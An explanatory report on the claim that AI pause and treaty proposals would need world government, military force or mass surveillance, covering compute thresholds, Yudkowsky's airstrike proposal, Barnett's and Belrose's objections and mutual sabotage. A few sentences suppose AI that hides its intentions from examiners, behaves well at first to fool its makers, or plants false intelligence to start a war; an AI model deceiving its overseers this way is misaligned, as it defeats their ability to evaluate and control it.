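# Charges that AI pause and treaty proposals imply global authoritarian enforcement, 2023 onward

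## What do AI pause and treaty proposals ask for?

An AI pause, or moratorium, is a halt to the training of AI systems above some level of capability or computing power. Companies can agree on one among themselves, a government can impose one by law, and states can write one into a treaty. Proposals of all three kinds have circulated since March 2023, when researchers and executives began to sign *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Supporters of a pause fear that companies will build superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. Many of them think this could cause human extinction.

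Opponents' objections include the loss of useful technology and the chance for China to catch up with American companies. Opponents also argue that a halt works only if everyone stops, and that making everyone stop would take a world government, military force or mass surveillance. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed relinquishment, a decision not to develop a technology judged too dangerous, for parts of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Critics answered, much as they do now, that only a totalitarian state could enforce it.

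### Training runs, chips and thresholds

To create a modern AI model, programmers set up a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Then, in a training run, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights as it processes vast amounts of text or images. Afterwards, anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on far less hardware, perhaps a few dozen chips, and copies are easy to send over the internet. Most pause proposals therefore target training, which regulators have a better chance of observing.

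Researchers measure the computing power used in a training run, or compute, in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Developers kept up this pace mainly by buying more GPUs, specialised processors first designed for computer graphics, because the chips themselves improved much more slowly.

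This makes frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, physically conspicuous. Data and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and they need electricity and cooling. According to Sastry and colleagues, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, large for early 2024, draws more than 25 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the biggest site, which serves the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts of capacity in November 2026. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

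Outsiders can find such places without anyone's permission. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, describes how the institute measures chillers and cooling towers on satellite photographs, infers the site's power capacity and checks the result against building permits. The supply chain for the most advanced AI chips is also narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of them, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

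Satellite detection has limits. Sastry and colleagues point out that an owner could put a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and that developers may learn to spread one training run over many smaller sites. Satellite images also don't show what the chips are computing. Data center owners would have to monitor their customers' work and report on it, which raises questions of privacy. When Epoch AI opened its database, the 13 American sites in it held only about 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. Satellites can find the largest sites, but an inspector who wanted to account for every chip would need sales records, customs data and probably espionage.

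Lawmakers and treaty drafters also need a threshold they can apply before a model exists and can be tested. Compute works fairly well for this because developers plan it in advance and more of it has tended to bring more capability. A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a developer must report a training run, get a license for it, or forgo it.

Any such limit on compute becomes less effective with algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 40 in five years and one in a little over eight.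 They conclude that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and that watching data centers would no longer be enough. The trend comes from years of open competition, and a ban on large experiments would presumably slow it, though nobody knows by how much. Still, the trend explains why so much of the dispute is about how long a halt would last. Enforcing a six-month halt requires a government to watch a handful of companies, while a thirty-year halt might require it to watch every laptop or stop the research that makes laptops sufficient.

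### From a voluntary pause to a prohibition

The 2023 letter asked for very little enforcement. Its signatories, including Elon Musk and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. If the labs did not act quickly, they said, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how the pause would be verified.

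A week later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) narrowed the request to "a very small pool of actors", leaving out AI research in general and products already on the market. The institute suggested that a compute threshold could define which training runs had to stop. The letter's signatories also wanted regulators to track "large pools of computational capability". This monitoring would have continued after the six-month pause, but it would have applied to industrial facilities.

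The leading companies did not heed the request, as Greg Otto of the trade publication CyberScoop later noted. Some critics had dismissed the idea from the start on practical grounds. Greg Benson, chief scientist at the software company SnapLogic, said in ITPro's *What would pausing AI development actually achieve?* that a pause was "virtually impossible" because individuals could already build and run their own language models. If he is right, a pause would have to be enforced in private homes to work. But he was speaking of language models in general, and the letter concerned only systems beyond GPT-4, which individuals could not train.

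Later in 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity whose community takes extinction risks from AI seriously, hosted a written debate on pausing. In *Pause For Thought*, a review on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander sorted the positions into five: a simple pause, a surgical pause, a regulatory pause, a total stop and no pause. He found that the participants roughly agreed on what a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban frontier models, for example those that took more compute than GPT-4, and enforce the ban at home by monitoring high-performance chips. They would respond to countries that stayed outside by blocking chip exports and using the ordinary diplomatic tools of arms control.

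The open letter asks for a simple pause, which nobody in the debate would defend. According to Alexander, labs already need more than six months to prepare between big training runs, so such a pause might not stop anything. Chips would keep improving in the meantime, and progress could jump when the pause ended.

A surgical pause starts later, when dangerous AI is close, and lasts only as long as the leading developers can stop without being overtaken. They use that time for safety research. In Alexander's example, if China is two years behind, the West pauses for just under two years. A conditional pause is similar, but regulators or companies decide in advance which test results count as dangerous, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers without help. A developer whose model reaches that point halts until it can show that the risk is under control. In principle, a single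 leading company could carry out a surgical pause on its own, with no treaty or inspectors. But the pause is hard to time, because nobody can be sure when danger is near or how far behind the rivals are.

Under a regulatory pause, development waits until a competent authority exists and then proceeds under its supervision. David Manheim, a policy researcher, had in mind something like the FDA, the American drug regulator, with a fast track for small models and close scrutiny for new frontier ones. Licensing is one form of this, in which a developer must have government permission before it trains or releases certain systems. It requires a state that can audit and punish companies, as most states already do in medicine and nuclear power. Alexander expects such a regulator to be overcautious and perhaps to stop progress altogether, much as he thinks housing regulators have in San Francisco.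 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who opposes most forms of pause partly because he fears where enforcement would lead, was willing to consider licensing.

Proposals for a total stop ask for far more. Supporters favor a stop when they expect an advanced AI to deceive its examiners, or to be dangerous even during testing, so that no regulator could safely approve it. The most detailed plan of this kind is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its view that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. Some companies have already released models above the forbidden level; the researchers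 estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Members would also restrict research into better algorithms, because continued improvements would otherwise make dangerous training possible on consumer machines. These restrictions might last for decades.

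The most sweeping demand is the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the first signatories ranged from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon. The proposed ban is indefinite, though people often call it permanent, and a government that never judged the two conditions met could keep it in force for good. The statement specifies no threshold, inspectors or penalties, so how much it would restrict liberty depends entirely on who turns it into law. Scher and colleagues offer their treaty as one example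 of what it could mean in practice.

### One charge, three claims

"Authoritarian" covers at least three separate claims about these proposals, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The first charge is that enforcement needs a world government, a global authority able to compel states. It starts from a point that advocates concede, that a halt by one or two countries would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt alone would gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese halt would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. A lasting halt therefore has to cover every country able to build advanced AI. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed any pause in the 2023 debate, argued that most such treaties fail and that a successful one would involve some level of global tyranny. Manheim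 replied that most treaties do some good even when they fall short, and that none so far has produced a tyranny. The dispute depends largely on the difference between a world government and a treaty, which states join and may leave.

A second claim is that enforcement needs military coercion. Belrose expected countries inside a pause to feel "a temptation to wage war" on those outside it before the outsiders' research got too far, and she quoted the passage on airstrikes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article. This could happen without a world government, since a coalition or one strong state can bomb a data center in a country it does not rule. Alexander mentioned a milder form of coercion, Israel's covert efforts to slow Iran's nuclear programme, and warned that great powers using such methods against each other would risk a wider conflict.

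The third claim, that enforcement needs mass monitoring, concerns citizens more than states. Targeted inspection covers large data centers, chip makers and frontier developers, while mass surveillance covers the general population or ordinary computing, without suspicion against the people concerned. A government could impose mass surveillance on its own citizens without a treaty or an army. The size of today's data centers weakens the claim for the near future and algorithmic progress strengthens it for the longer term, but neither has much bearing on whether one state would attack another.

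Critics can mean any of the three as a claim about what advocates want or about where the policy would lead regardless. The claim about what advocates want is mostly wrong. None of the proposals described above includes a world government or the monitoring of home computers, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and call doing so "certainly not morally desirable." Force is a partial exception, because their draft begins with diplomacy and sanctions but lets members escalate to other means of disrupting a forbidden project, and Yudkowsky was more explicit about using force.

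The more serious critics instead predict what a pause would lead to. Belrose presented war and illegal labs as foreseeable effects of a pause, not as anyone's aim. Barnett argued that an indefinite pause would either collapse or require ever more draconian international pressure to sustain. The advocates' good intentions do not rebut either prediction, and Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they consider that risk lower than on the present course.

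Alexander also replied with a prediction. He called the fear of world dictatorship "silly" because global treaties usually fail by going unsigned or not working, and because even voters who dislike AI would withdraw their support once a ban affected their laptops or gaming rigs. This forecast is plausible, but it is an awkward defence of a long halt because it assumes the halt would break down before it became tyrannical. Barnett made this point in an email that Alexander published with the post, arguing that anyone who thinks such a regime is too far-fetched to come about has reason not to campaign for an indefinite pause at all.

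## Did the 2023 call for a halt propose bombing data centers?

Yes, it proposed that governments be willing to bomb a data center if a country outside an international agreement to halt AI development built one for large-scale AI training. The proposal appeared in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, published in TIME in March 2023 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thought the open letter's six-month pause was far too weak and wanted governments to agree on an indefinite worldwide halt. He did not propose that private citizens attack data centers or that anyone use nuclear weapons against them, although people have since accused him of both.

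### The enforcement passage

Yudkowsky set out the whole scheme in three paragraphs near the end of the article. The halt would have "no exceptions, including for governments or militaries", because China would have to see that the United States was also giving up the technology and was not seeking an advantage. Including militaries makes enforcement much harder, since inspectors would need to check computing at military sites, which states guard closely. He considered a single exemption, for AI trained only on problems in biology, but said he would drop it at once if it complicated matters.

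Under the proposal, governments would shut down the large GPU clusters, set a ceiling on the compute anyone could use for training, and "move it downward over the coming years" as training methods became more efficient. The proposal didn't specify a starting limit or a minimum. If algorithms kept improving at their historical pace, the ceiling would have to fall steeply just to keep capabilities from increasing. A limit that at first affected a few companies could eventually affect universities and small firms.

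Yudkowsky's demand to "track all GPUs sold" is, read literally, his broadest, since gaming computers also contain GPUs. A sales register would record who bought chips but not what they ran on them. He probably meant data-center chips, because the rest of his paragraph concerns large clusters, but he did not say so.

In the sentence that made the article famous, Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In the next paragraph, he asked them to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and asked nuclear-armed allies to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop large training runs. He didn't mention any warning, sanctions or sabotage before an airstrike, or say how large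 a cluster had to be or who would judge the intelligence.

In notes he published over the next two days, Yudkowsky explained why his proposal included airstrikes. He wrote that a plan requiring every country to join voluntarily would be impossible, but that a coalition of nuclear powers might manage without Russia if it was willing to strike a Russian data center. Because the coalition could use force against holdouts instead of getting every country's consent, his plan did not require a world government. He did not expect any of this to happen.

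### What the press made of it

The harshest account was Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, which claimed Yudkowsky wanted the world to bomb GPU clusters and "threaten to nuke countries" that continued their research. Futurism wrote that he wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary", though it also printed the airstrike sentence. Business Insider led with his demand to "shut it all down" and his view that the open letter did not go far enough. A reporter soon raised Yudkowsky's article at a White House press briefing.

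Vice's headline is a fair inference, because Yudkowsky ranks preventing extinction by AI above preventing nuclear war and expects extinction if anyone builds a superhuman AI under present conditions. The claim about threatening to nuke countries is wrong. On 31 March he explained that governments should strike with conventional weapons, even if the target country had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate with them. The nuclear risk would come from that retaliation, and he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first.

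The original wording supports him, since he wrote of running a risk of nuclear exchange, never of starting one. But he mentioned an airstrike and a nuclear exchange in neighboring paragraphs without explaining how one might lead to the other, and even some longtime followers of his work seem to have misread him.

In his 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky complained that opponents still quoted him as calling for "bombing datacenters", and added that TIME had given him only one day to write the article. He never wrote those two words. They are hard to fault as a paraphrase, because an airstrike is a bombing, but they mislead by leaving out who would do it and when. He meant airstrikes by states defending a halt that already covered most of the world, which he contrasted with a man who truck-bombs one data center while all the others keep running.

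He wrote the essay after an attack of the second kind, an attempt in April 2026 to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that both protest groups condemned the violence and said the suspect had never been a member. Yudkowsky condemned it too, and argued that, morality aside, such attacks could not work. He argued that an AI company would replace a leader who disappeared, and that if the company collapsed, others would buy the chips it had planned to use. Stopping 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of people, he wrote, but only delay everyone's death slightly.

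Yudkowsky's argument against private violence rests on the same premise as his call for airstrikes, that only a halt in every country would help and only governments can bring one about. He is therefore consistent in accepting state force and rejecting private violence. His reasoning won't stop someone who reasons badly from attacking, and he admits that a movement's leaders cannot prevent every such attack.

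### Does every law rest on force?

The day after the article appeared, Yudkowsky defended it by arguing that people who defy a law go to jail, and guards may shoot them if they try to escape. He said an effective treaty may likewise mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people outright. He thought it more honest to state these consequences than to use euphemisms, and he invited critics to argue that his treaty was not worth them.

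By 2026 he had explained more fully that lawful force is different because it comes from a short list of known sources, and the people subject to it can predict and avoid it. Just as someone who pays his taxes has no reason to fear the tax authorities, a government that built no forbidden data center would have no reason to fear the coalition.

This is a good answer to people who say that any call for an enforced treaty is a call for violence, since by that standard a call for a speed limit would be one too. But if all law rests on force, that fact can't help anyone decide which laws are worth having, and an airstrike has little in common with an arrest. Police usually seize one suspect, and a court later decides whether they were right. An airstrike kills whoever is in the building, based on secret intelligence that may be mistaken. The technicians and their neighbors can't protect themselves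 by obeying the law, because their government decided to build the data center.

Most treaties depend on force much less than criminal law does. A country that breaks a trade agreement, for example, can expect its partners to withdraw concessions. When governments punish a violation more severely, they generally turn to economic sanctions long before they consider war.

One reader who replied to *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but disputed that it comes from states. Governments can use force capriciously and exempt their own leaders from the rules. When the English Parliament fought Charles I, the reader argued, it drew its legitimacy from norms the king had violated. This objection applies to a halt on AI because the countries enforcing it would probably be those with the largest AI programs. Other countries could predict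 and avoid the use of force only if the enforcing countries kept to the limits themselves, which is the best argument for Yudkowsky's refusal to exempt militaries.

### Striking a country that never signed

A country outside the agreement has not accepted its rules, so it cannot break them. Its position differs from that of citizens who dislike a tax, because they live under the legislature that imposed it. One critic of Yudkowsky imagined Uganda training an AI to find a cure for a local disease, and states with which it had no treaty threatening to bomb it unless it stopped.

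Yudkowsky answers that consent matters less as the danger spreads. In his view, a product that harms only its willing buyers is a private matter, while one that harms bystanders concerns the city or country. He argues that superintelligence would kill people on the other side of the planet, so those people have a say in whether anyone builds it. This explains why outsiders have a stake in what Uganda does, but not who decides whether the Ugandan project is dangerous. Uganda and the coalition would presumably disagree about that.

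International law mostly supports the critics. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not bind a state without its consent. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. A coalition cannot add a third exception by signing a treaty among its members.

Self-defence would be difficult to claim. Some governments and lawyers extend it to imminent attacks, but a data center under construction may be years away from producing anything dangerous, and its owners may not intend to harm anyone.

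The Security Council is a more promising route because it can declare a situation a threat to peace and authorise force against any country, whatever treaties that country has signed. If all five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) feared superintelligence as Yudkowsky does, they could probably win enough votes to approve a strike on North Korea, his example in the 2026 essay. In his notes of March 2023, however, the country building the data center was Russia, which could veto the resolution.

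Yudkowsky conceded at the time that most international agreements, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, bind only their signatories. He called an alliance that announced strikes on non-members "extraordinary". He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. Without that strike, he wrote, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons by the time it invaded Kuwait.

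Critics replied that Israel had acted alone, unlawfully, and under no treaty. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the strike within two weeks as a violation of the UN Charter. Osirak is also a poor match for Yudkowsky's proposal because Israel, the attacker, had not signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Iraq had. Historians disagree about whether the strike worked, and some think it led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger weapons program in secret.

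Osirak is better evidence that a state can sometimes destroy a facility abroad without starting a wider war. Israel did it again in 2007, when it bombed a suspected reactor in Syria. In both cases, though, a nuclear-armed country attacked one that had no nuclear weapons, and neither case is much evidence of what Russia or China would do.

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders pointed instead to biological weapons, arguing that members of the Biological Weapons Convention would at least consider using force if a country outside it openly began to produce them. That is plausible, but governments slowed the spread of both nuclear and biological weapons without a treaty commitment to bomb every outsider who tried to build them. Yudkowsky was asking for such a commitment in advance.

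### The charge of nuclear brinkmanship

Vice argued that the United States and China were the countries most likely to attack each other's data centers under Yudkowsky's plan, and that either would treat such an attack as the start of a war. The American military had recently shot down a Chinese balloon over US territory, Vice reasoned, so it was unlikely to tolerate an airstrike on San Antonio.

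One critic expected a nuclear-armed country outside Yudkowsky's coalition to react to a threat against its data centers much as the United States would react to one from China. In the critic's example, China's president, Xi Jinping, gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or China will bomb data centers in Silicon Valley. The American government would almost certainly refuse, because it would suspect a bluff and expect more demands if it gave in. It would probably also speed up its research and hide its data centers. At the deadline, China would have to back down or risk a nuclear war, and neither would make AI safer.

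The comparison is somewhat unfair to Yudkowsky. Xi in this story threatens alone and promises nothing about China's own AI, whereas the coalition would include most of the world's great powers and ask outsiders to give up only what its members already had. Still, national pride and the fear of further demands would remain, and a government that thought superintelligence was a fantasy might see the coalition's restraint as an opportunity.

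Yudkowsky's main worry was miscalculation. If the allies believed, even wrongly, that a Russian data center could kill everyone, they would strike it regardless of Russian threats. The worst case would be for Russia to go ahead because it expected them to back down. He therefore argued that the allies should make their intentions clear well in advance. He blames both world wars on governments that failed to do this.

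This is fairly conventional deterrence theory, and a clear warning is usually safer than a vague one. But a public commitment is hard to abandon. If the allies later came to doubt their intelligence, or the danger itself, they could not leave the data center alone without weakening every other warning they had given.

Much of the disagreement is about how likely extinction is. Suppose, for illustration, that a strike has a 10 percent chance of leading to a nuclear war that kills two billion people, for an expected loss of 200 million lives. Preventing extinction would save about eight billion, so a strike certain to prevent it would be worth the risk if the data center had more than a 2.5 percent chance of killing everyone. On these numbers, such a strike would be worth the risk at 20 percent, contrary to some critics who said that Yudkowsky's plan made sense at his own near-certainty of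 doom but was insane at 20 percent.

The critics' case is stronger when they question whether a strike would prevent anything. It might only delay the project or drive it underground. The intelligence might also be false, as it was about Iraq's weapons in 2003, and one critic suggested that a scheming AI could plant false reports of hidden clusters to start a war. Countries frightened enough to risk a nuclear exchange could also cut off a country outside the agreement from chips and trade, and spend enormous sums on safety research.

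In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, restated the proposal more carefully. They propose a strict limit on unmonitored chips and describe how the great powers should respond if North Korea began to build a forbidden data center. The powers would first explain that the project terrified them and ask North Korea to stop. If it refused, they would destroy the site by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional airstrike, even under threat of nuclear retaliation, "because datacenters can kill more people than nuclear weapons".

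The diplomacy and milder methods are improvements on the article, but the willingness to risk nuclear retaliation has not changed, and at least one hostile reviewer singled it out. North Korea is an easier case than Russia. Yudkowsky estimates that it has about 50 warheads and expects it not to use them because doing so would be suicidal. Russia has thousands and could do far more damage in return.

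### Sabotage without a treaty

Six months before the book appeared, three authors with much better connections in Washington also wrote about attacks on data centers: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), they predicted that no great power would let a rival use AI to gain lasting dominance. The threatened power would spy on the rival's project and disrupt training with cyberattacks. If these failed, it could physically attack the rival's data centers.

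The three call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because neither would survive retaliation. The standoff needs no treaty, since each state acts in its own interest. They also think a moratorium would fail without a threat of force behind it, which is close to what Yudkowsky wrote two years earlier.

Yet their paper caused far less outcry than the TIME article. One reason is that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang presented sabotage largely as a forecast, whereas Yudkowsky told governments what to do. But the three also advise governments to prepare for sabotage and to make the threat of it credible, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. A little evidence suggests that states already see computing facilities as targets. In April 2026, during the war with Iran, an American and Israeli airstrike damaged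 the GPU facility of Sharif University in Tehran, according to the Iranian news agency Tasnim. But that was one strike among many in an ordinary war, so it is weak evidence about whether a state would start a war over AI.

The paper also reads like defence planning, with milder measures before severe ones. In an online discussion of it, a participant who worked in Washington policy could not see why AI specialists treated any mention of military force as a blunder. Security officials already accept armed responses to some cyberattacks. In Washington, this participant wrote, the real gaffe would be to call AI a major threat to national security and then rule out force. Another participant recalled people calling Yudkowsky's airstrike remark one of the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy, mostly on the evidence that opponents had mocked it.

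Readership and purpose probably mattered too. Yudkowsky wrote for the general public, in an article that included an email about a little girl's lost tooth, and he wanted everyone to stop, including the American military. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote for security officials in the language of nuclear deterrence, and their plan allowed the United States to keep building AI.

The mutual sabotage plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* may well be more dangerous than Yudkowsky's. His coalition would have agreed on what was forbidden, and its most likely target would be an isolated country. Under mutual sabotage, each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far, and the most important targets are in the United States and China. Cyberattacks might stop a project before anyone considered missiles, which is a real advantage. But the objection that airstrikes on data centers could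 start a nuclear war applies at least as strongly to *Superintelligence Strategy* as to the TIME article.

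## Would a lasting halt require a world government?

A halt probably would not require a world government for the first few years, because few countries can build frontier AI today, and the United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips to the rest. A halt lasting several decades is a harder case, and many opponents of a pause think only a world government could sustain it. Matthew Barnett made the fullest argument for this in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, his September 2023 contribution to the debate hosted by the Centre for Effective Altruism.

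### Barnett's argument

In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Governments often extend temporary bans, so a pause on AI could well become indefinite.
2. A country that broke an indefinite halt could grow enormously rich, perhaps richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined.
3. Governments cannot stop one another from defecting even when the reward is much smaller, as the survival of tax havens shows.
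4. A halt of more than a few decades would therefore need very strong global coordination, and probably a world government.
5. Unless every country joined willingly, creating that government might mean war against those that refused.

Barnett concluded that nobody should campaign for an indefinite pause, because the campaign would be futile if a world government can't be achieved and its success would be dangerous if one can. He also expected such a government to police its citizens closely, because the cost of training AI models keeps falling.

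He wrote that a long enough halt would probably require a global police state, though he called this conclusion uncertain and said that advocates of a halt did not necessarily favor one. He would accept one himself if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he thought the evidence fell well short of showing that.

Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of legal limits, with no fixed end date, that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. He gave no figure for how likely such limits were to lead to a world government. He thought a police state would become necessary after a few decades, which is much longer than the ten-year threshold in his estimate.

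AI companies already face a small version of the problem Barnett describes. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez explains that a company that slows down can lose customers, investors and its best researchers to rivals, so none wants to go first. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. A national government can solve this by holding every company in the country to the same rules. Countries have no government above them, which is why, on Barnett's argument, a lasting halt would require one.

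### Do temporary bans last?

Barnett divided past moratoriums into those that ended quickly and those that became indefinite bans. Biologists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and the American government ended its 2014 moratorium on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. His indefinite bans included those on human cloning and heritable changes to human genes, as well as the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which led to a treaty in 1963. He also cited Germany, where a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident turned into a complete phase-out.

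Some of these cases are weaker evidence than they appear. Germany had passed a nuclear phase-out law in 2002, and Angela Merkel's government had postponed the phase-out months before Fukushima, so the German moratorium restored an older policy. The Soviet Union broke the moratorium on nuclear tests in 1961, two years before the test ban treaty.

Barnett's reasons for expecting AI to follow the same path are better than his examples. Regulators who asked companies to prove a system safe might wait for decades, because an AI could hide its intentions even under close examination. Officials would have good reason to fear the jump in capability that might follow the end of a ban. People worried about their jobs might also help keep the ban in place.

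In *This Time Is Always Different* (July 2026), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made the stronger claim that the world had never seen a committee hold back a big change until it judged the change good, and then allow it. He thought such committees had typically kept blocking, and that the powers needed for a global pause "seem scary huge". A possible counterexample is recombinant DNA research, which biologists stopped and then let resume after meeting in 1975 and agreeing on safety rules. But they had stopped their own experiments and wanted to get back to them, which would not be true of a global regulator.

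Katja Grace, an AI researcher who wants dangerous development stopped soon, thinks there is little risk that it would never restart. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares the worry to that of a burning man who won't let anyone put out the fire in case he can never get warm again. If AI is so valuable, she argues, people are unlikely to forget about it. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger wolajacy fears that people would remember AI but still be unable to revive it, because progress depends on a huge flow of investment and a pause would probably frighten investors away for a long time.

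Grace seems to have the better case as long as countries compete. If the first country to restart could become as rich as Barnett says, a halt would be hard to keep and easy to end, which counts against his premise that bans get extended. Both premises could hold under a world government with no rivals to fear, but that does not explain how the halt would last long enough to produce such a government. A halt that continued because investors had lost interest, as in wolajacy's scenario, would need no enforcement.

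When a reader objected that competition would force governments to lift a pause, Barnett replied that he had said a short pause could plausibly become indefinite, but had not claimed this was very likely. He was unsure whether a brief pause would do good or harm.

### Tax havens and the reward for cheating

Barnett chose tax havens because governments broadly agree that they want to tax capital, yet any country that cuts its rate attracts money from the others. Repeated international efforts have failed to end this. If countries defect for some extra capital, he reasoned, they will surely defect for machines that can replace human labor.

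The comparison makes Barnett's case look stronger than it is in one respect, because an AI haven would be harder to set up than a tax haven. A small island can become a tax haven with little more than a statute and some lawyers, but to become an AI haven it would need thousands of advanced chips, which it would have to buy from companies in countries that had probably joined the agreement. Large countries also tolerate tax havens partly because their own companies and rich citizens use them. They can get further when they try, as in 2021, when more than 130 governments accepted a minimum corporate tax of 15 percent. But the United States later negotiated an exemption for its own multinationals, which supports Barnett's case. An AI treaty may likewise be at greater risk from its most powerful members than from small islands.

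One reader questioned whether a country would gain anything by defecting. A pause makes sense only if advanced AI would probably kill everyone, the reader argued, and then the defecting country's people would die too. Governments would only have to refrain from suicide, which should be easier than giving up wealth. Barnett replied that governments would never all believe this, because the arguments for extinction are speculative and a dangerous AI might behave well at first to fool its makers. He is probably right that some governments would remain unconvinced, and this is a serious problem for a treaty because the country least worried about AI has the most to gain from leaving.

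The same reader pointed out that human cloning is strongly taboo and that no police state enforces the taboo. Barnett gave several reasons to expect a weaker taboo on AI. Well-funded companies are already trying to build advanced AI, which he doubted had ever been true of cloning. The payoff from AI is larger and comes sooner than the payoff from cloning. People use the same kinds of chips for video games, and few feel disgust at GPT-4. A developer can also train a model once and then copy it, whereas each human clone would take the same effort again.

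He conceded, however, that a taboo might halt AI for many decades without a world government. He thought this possible but not probable, so his claim that a long halt needs a world government is a judgement of likelihood, for which he gave no numerical estimate.

The long-lasting international bans on his own list have survived without a world government. The nuclear test treaty of 1963 survived even though two nuclear powers never signed it and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Its members could tolerate this because a French test did not undo the benefits of the treaty. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, an AI treaty would have to bind everyone with a large enough data center.

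### Would governments accept tyranny to keep a halt?

Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause was a bad idea whether or not it became global. She thought governments were unlikely ever to establish a global pause that did what advocates wanted. Each country would gain so much money and military power by staying out, or by signing and cheating, that she did not expect anyone to persuade them all, especially if superhuman AI were only three to ten years away. She noted that the Chinese public is among the most optimistic about AI. She did not consider the ban on chemical weapons an encouraging precedent, because chemical weapons are far less useful than AI.

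If governments managed a global pause, she expected enforcement to raise the risk of permanent global tyranny so much that the pause would do more harm than good. She left most of that argument to Barnett. Most of her essay is about a pause in only some countries. She predicted that the least cautious researchers would work for laboratories abroad and that the pausing countries would quarrel, perhaps violently, over when to end the pause.

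Belrose can consistently hold both views, but if a global pause is as unlikely as she thinks, a campaign for one can add only a limited amount to the risk of tyranny. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a global pause by 2 percentage points, and a pause has a 25 percent chance of ending in permanent tyranny. The campaign then adds half a percentage point to the risk of tyranny. Whether that is too much depends on how much the campaign reduces the danger from AI.

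Like Alexander, a reader of Barnett's essay expected people and governments to drop an indefinite pause rather than accept totalitarianism, though the reader gave no numbers. The reader could not imagine Western countries agreeing to total surveillance or letting other states impose it on them.

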